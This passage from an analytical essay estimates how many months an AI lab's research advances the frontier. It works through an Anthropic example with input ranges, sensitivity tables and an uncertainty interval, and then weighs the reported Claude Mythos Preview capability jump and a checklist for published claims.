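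We can put such a chance directly into the calculation instead of guessing a single value for D. If p is the chance that another lab finds the method in a given year, and it stays constant, then:

h = −ln(1 − p) / 12

expected delay avoided at first = (1 − e^(−h × m)) / h

For a 10x gain worth 10.2 months, the expected delay is 9.8 months if p is 10%, 7.7 months if p is 50% and 4.5 months if p is 90%. The differences are modest at first because the delay is capped at 10.2 months, but they grow with time. After two years, the chance that nobody else would have found the method is 81% if p is 10% and 1% if p is 90%.

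A lab's method contributes less if other labs would soon have found a substitute. If the lab's method is worth 3x and the substitute would have been worth 2x, the lab's remaining contribution is 1.5x, or 1.8 months. Had DeepSeek never developed multi-head latent attention, for instance, other labs could have kept saving memory with Google's earlier method.

A method counts as a substitute only if it would replace the lab's innovation. The field will also find unrelated improvements, but the months formula already includes those in the growth of effective compute, so subtracting them again would understate the lab's contribution.

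### Where the staff and capital would have gone

If a lab had never existed, most of its researchers would still have worked somewhere, and some of its money would have gone to its competitors. An estimate that removes the researchers and money along with the lab treats them as if they wouldn't have existed without it.

If a lab has 15% of the field's research input, A is 3, and labs don't duplicate each other's work, removing all of that lab's input for a year would set the field back by a factor of 1.18. But if four fifths of that input would have gone to other labs, the field would lose only 3% of its input and be set back by a factor of 1.03. Epoch AI describes labs as often poaching researchers from one another and paying exorbitant amounts for the best, so most of a leading lab's staff would probably have had offers elsewhere. Anthropic's founders, for example, might have stayed at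 OpenAI.

However, the same researchers might not have made the same discoveries at other labs. A researcher whose manager had rejected a risky idea might have pursued it only at a new company. Concentrating researchers in one large lab could also reduce the number of different approaches they try.

A lab's contribution can be negative if it uses chips that another lab would have bought. In the example with two labs, suppose the leader would otherwise have bought the smaller lab's chips and trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the smaller lab keeps its 3x method secret, the frontier stays at 10^26, which is 0.8 months behind where it would have been without the lab. If the lab publishes the method, the frontier reaches 3 × 10^26, and the net multiplier is 2.5x instead of 3x.

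This depends on whether the leader could have had those chips. That is plausible for two American labs competing for a limited supply, but less so for DeepSeek. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Some were types Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and without DeepSeek, those would more likely have gone to another Chinese company than to OpenAI. Removing DeepSeek's chips therefore changes little at the frontier.

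A new lab can also bring in capital that would otherwise have gone to a different industry, or push rivals to raise more money to keep up. Without the lab, the field would then have had fewer chips and researchers, not just a different distribution of them. Nobody can observe how investors would have behaved, so the analyst should repeat the calculation under different assumptions about how much of the lab's resources would have gone to its rivals, from none to nearly all.

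For a single innovation, the better comparison is usually with what the same lab would have worked on instead. If its researchers would have spent the time on a project with an expected gain of 1.2x, choosing a 3x method added only 2.5x. Labs know which projects they turned down but rarely publish the list.

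## Working an estimate through with its uncertainty

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much later the frontier would have reached its current level without the past year of Anthropic's research. Anthropic publishes too little about its methods and training compute to allow ablation experiments or a reliable regression, so the analyst starts from an estimate of Anthropic's share of field-wide progress.

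### The inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period (T) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | Chosen |
| Lab share (s) | 5% | 11% | 25% | Assumed |
| Field-wide rate (A) | 2x | 10x | 50x | Sourced: Anson Ho's estimate and 80% interval |
| Compute growth (g) | 4x | 5x | 6x | Sourced: Epoch AI's trend and 90% interval |
| Part of the gain unavailable to others (u) | 10% | 25% | 60% | Assumed |

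An input can have a source without having been measured. The range for A is one researcher's judgement after reading the literature, while the range for g comes from a trend in compute estimates.

Nobody has measured Anthropic's share. Five labs with equal research input would get 20% each, so a share of 25% would mean Anthropic is slightly more productive than one of five equal labs, and 5% would mean it is one of twenty equal labs. The middle values for s and u are geometric means, so each is above its low value by the same factor as it is below its high value.

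The last input is the fraction of the year's gain, in logarithms, that other labs would still lack by year's end. If Anthropic makes small discoveries steadily and other labs would find each one after the same lag, this fraction is the lag in months divided by 12. The range of 10% to 60% then corresponds to a lag of about one to seven months. The calculation also assumes that all of Anthropic's gains reach the frontier, which is reasonable only while its best model is at least as good as any rival's.

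### From the inputs to months

Multiplying the months formula for a lab's share by u gives the net result:

months = 12 × u × s × T × ln A / (ln g + ln A)

In the middle case, Anthropic's gross multiplier is 10^0.11, or 1.29x. Effective compute grows by 5 × 10 = 50x a year, so the frontier normally takes 0.78 months to grow by 1.29x. Other labs would still lack a quarter of that gain, which leaves 0.19 months, or about six days.

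| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross multiplier | 1.04x | 1.29x | 2.66x |
| Gross months | 0.17 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| Net multiplier | 1.003x | 1.07x | 1.80x |
| Net months | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.3 |

The low case uses the highest value of g, because a field that adds compute faster makes up for a missing innovation sooner. The net result ranges from half a day in the low case to 40 days in the high case.

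### Which input matters most

To find out which input matters most, the analyst varies one at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input varied | Range | Net months | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part unavailable to others (u) | 10% to 60% | 0.08 to 0.47 | 6.0 |
| Lab share (s) | 5% to 25% | 0.09 to 0.44 | 5.0 |
| Field-wide rate (A) | 2x to 50x | 0.10 to 0.23 | 2.4 |
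| Compute growth (g) | 4x to 6x | 0.19 to 0.21 | 1.1 |

The two assumed inputs affect the answer far more than the two sourced ones. Raising A from 10x to 20x, for example, increases the answer by only 11%. Further research into how quickly rivals would have made the same discoveries would therefore improve this estimate much more than further research into compute growth.

The table shows only the effect of values inside the chosen ranges. The evidence on reasoning models was consistent with an independent-discovery lag of up to two years, much longer than the seven months assumed here. If other labs would have needed two years to find each of Anthropic's discoveries, the frontier without Anthropic would lack the previous year's discoveries as well as this year's. With the other inputs at their middle values, the delay would then be 1.6 months, longer than in the high case.

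### From ranges to an interval

The low and high cases are poor ends for an interval, because each assumes that every input is at an extreme at once. A simulation gives a more realistic spread:

1. Decide what probability each range stands for. Here, treat them all as 80% intervals, so that each input has a 10% chance of lying below its range and a 10% chance of lying above it.
2. Draw a value for the logarithm of each input from a bell curve with that interval. Logarithms suit these inputs because the uncertainty is in factors: A could plausibly be five times higher or five times lower than 10x.
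3. Discard impossible draws. A bell curve fitted to the range for A puts it below 1x, meaning that methods got worse, about 3% of the time. About 2% of draws put u above 100%.
4. Calculate the months for each set of draws and repeat several thousand times.
5. Sort the results, then report the median and the values that cut off the lowest and highest tenths.

A quick calculation by hand comes close. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio in the last column of the sensitivity table, square the logarithms, add the squares and take the square root:

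√(1.79² + 1.61² + 0.86² + 0.10²) = 2.56

The 80% interval spans a factor of about 13 (e^2.56), or a factor of 3.6 on either side of the middle. It runs from 0.05 to 0.70 months, or about two days to three weeks. Both ends would be slightly lower in a simulation, because a high A raises the result by less than a low A reduces it.

Dividing the product of all the optimistic ends by the product of all the pessimistic ends gives a spread of 79x instead of 13x. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four are beyond their unfavourable ends is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Usually, an input that is lower than expected is partly offset by another that is higher. Adding the logarithms of the spreads instead of their squares ignores this offsetting, and the error grows with each additional input.

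Some inputs may be correlated. A lab that takes unusual approaches might make more discoveries, and ones that rivals would take longer to find, so s and u would tend to be high together. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms widens the interval to between 0.04 and 0.90 months. The correlation could also be negative, because a lab might have a large share from working hard on the same obvious problems as its rivals, who would soon have made most of the same discoveries. A correlation of −0.5 narrows the interval to between 0.07 and 0.50 months.

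An analyst can include correlation in the hand calculation by adding 2 × correlation × the first logarithm × the second under the square root. In a simulation, the analyst draws the two inputs from a joint distribution. A and g are probably negatively correlated, because researchers often estimate A by subtracting compute growth from the total improvement. But g has so little effect on this result that the correlation hardly matters.

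A fair report of the result would be "about six days, with an 80% interval of two days to three weeks, assuming a lab share of 5% to 25% and that 10% to 60% of the gain was unavailable to others". The assumptions belong in the sentence because they account for most of the interval's width. An analyst who needs an average, for example to compare the benefit with a cost, should use the mean of the simulated results. The mean is about 0.3 months, well above the median because a few draws give much longer delays.

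### Why the regression gives a different number

In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, Anthropic's developer effect converts to a multiplier of 8.7x over small developers, but the interval is wide enough to include no advantage. At growth of 50x a year, a multiplier of 8.7x would be worth 6.6 months, 34 times the middle result of the share method.

The two figures are compatible because the regression measures Anthropic's efficiency relative to small developers, including whatever it gained from other labs' methods, while the share method estimates what Anthropic added to the frontier in one year. If Anthropic had copied every method it used, the regression could still give it 8.7x even though it had added nothing to the frontier.

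The same study's data on how the frontier advanced provide a check on the share method. Between the study's first and last periods, the top model's training compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, while progress shared by all developers was worth 7.5x. On a logarithmic scale, shared progress is 19% of the combined growth, whereas the middle case above attributes 59% of the growth in effective compute to methods. Using 19% would reduce the estimate for Anthropic from six days to two. But 19% is probably too low, because the factor of nearly 5,000 depends on the disputed compute figure for GPT-4.5.

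### A guess based on competition

In a 2023 forum discussion, a commenter guessed, without using multipliers, that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought timelines (the dates by which people expect AI to transform the world) forward by three to five months. Even the lower figure is more than twice the high case of the share method.

The commenter was thinking mainly of competition. They argued that OpenAI had almost no other rival at its level, so without Anthropic it would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later and felt less pressure to add features. They also cited Anthropic's long context window, which they thought OpenAI would now have to answer with something impressive. Anthropic could have had these effects without inventing a better training method, so a compute multiplier doesn't capture them.

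The original post's author replied that releasing a product some months earlier doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as many months. If ChatGPT had come out later, the established labs would have kept scaling and doing research, since they already had the money to do both at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it arrived. The commenter thought three to five months was, if anything, too low, because an early release attracts investment and talent that speed up everything afterwards. The author doubted this, since other releases would soon have attracted the same investors. Earlier attention from policymakers might also have slowed the field.

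The reply is the stronger argument about the conversion. At growth of 50x a year, bringing the frontier forward by three to five months requires 2.7 to 5.1 times as much effective compute. An earlier release date doesn't supply that by itself, but extra investment could supply some of it. If competition raised compute growth from 4x to 5x for a year, with A at 10x, the frontier would be 0.7 months ahead. That is less than the commenter's guess but more than three times the middle estimate for Anthropic's research. A lab's largest effect on the frontier could therefore be the extra investment it prompts through competition, which a list of its innovations would not include.

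### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Another comparison is with the lab's own capability trend. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's previous trend. Anthropic measures this trend with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes this version, which combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

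The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic released nine days later, puts the trend based on eight models at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, or 5.1 months.

The original system card describes the same jump as a change in slope. Progress after the breakpoint was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before it, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose. The title *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) reflects the highest ratio, since 4.3 times two months is 8.6 months, but the slope behind that ratio is based on only two models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), read the later system card's graph as about six months of progress in two.

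The error bars are also wide. Anthropic calls those for Mythos Preview "quite large" because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely. In July 2026, Anthropic gave a 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. That interval is 8.1 points wide, or about seven months of progress at 13.6 points a year.

The result seems not to depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 used only 11 evaluations, on which Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. Opus 4.7 had been about one point above the trend, so the smaller set also suggests that Mythos Preview was roughly five points above the trend. However, all these scores come from Anthropic, which considers benchmark selection its greatest source of uncertainty.

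A bigger problem is that the five months above trend could come from new methods, a larger training run or both. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. If Anthropic trained both on the same amount of text, Mythos used five times the training compute. Compute would normally have grown 1.3x in the two months between the models, so the extra compute is 3.8x. At combined growth of 15x to 50x a year, that is equivalent to 4.1 to 5.9 months of progress, enough to explain the whole jump without any new method. But price is a weak guide to size, because a company can charge more for a model if customers will pay it.

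Other evidence doesn't settle the matter:

- *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who expected that scaling up or improving pre-training was a large part of the explanation. He guessed that the model used about 10^27 FLOP. A larger run would count as compute growth and a better one as innovation, so his view is compatible with either.
- Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It was ruling out the possibility that AI assistance had caused them, and did not report how much came from extra compute. It withheld the details from the public but gave more to outside reviewers.
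- Opus 4.7 came out almost at the same time as Mythos Preview and stayed close to the old trend. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), concludes that Mythos was above the trend because of its extra size. A new method would probably have helped both models.
- Claude Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 in July and became the first Opus model above the trend. If it is smaller than Mythos 5, size can't be the full explanation for its score, although Anthropic could have distilled it from a larger model.

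The jump is also relative to Anthropic's past, not to the field's frontier. Todd reports outside estimates that place Mythos Preview on the existing trend when converted to Epoch AI's index. He suggests that Anthropic had been behind and may have caught up, in which case the jump moved the frontier forward by much less than five months. Anthropic's own descriptions also depend on the comparison. In June 2026, it said that Mythos 5 departed from the line fitted before Mythos Preview but remained on the established trend.

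We can still compare the jump with the share method by making two assumptions. If half of the 5.1 months came from new methods and a quarter of that gain was unavailable to other labs, the net contribution would be 0.6 months, near the top of the interval of 0.05 to 0.70 months. This agreement is mildly reassuring at best, because the half is a guess and the quarter is the same assumption we used before.

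### A checklist for published claims

The checklist below works for any claim that a lab's innovation was worth a certain multiplier or number of months. The last column applies it to the claim that Mythos Preview was five months ahead.

| Check | What to ask | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reference method | What is the comparison, and did anyone tune it as carefully as the new method? | Anthropic's earlier models, which used various methods |
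| Scale | At how much training compute does the gain hold? | Unknown; outside guess of 10^27 FLOP |
| Capability measure | Is it prediction error, one benchmark or a broad index, and who chose the tests? | A broad index of mostly internal benchmarks, chosen by Anthropic |
| Gross or net | Has anyone subtracted what other labs would have found or already had? | Gross, and it includes any extra compute |
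| Growth rate | Do the months assume growth in compute alone, in effective compute or in an index? | 13.6 index points a year, Anthropic's own trend |
| Date of the counterfactual | When does the comparison with a world without the innovation apply? | April 2026, compared with a continued trend and not with a world without Anthropic |
| Interval | How wide is the range, what probability does it cover, and which inputs are assumptions? | Error bars of several months on the score, before any doubt about the cause |
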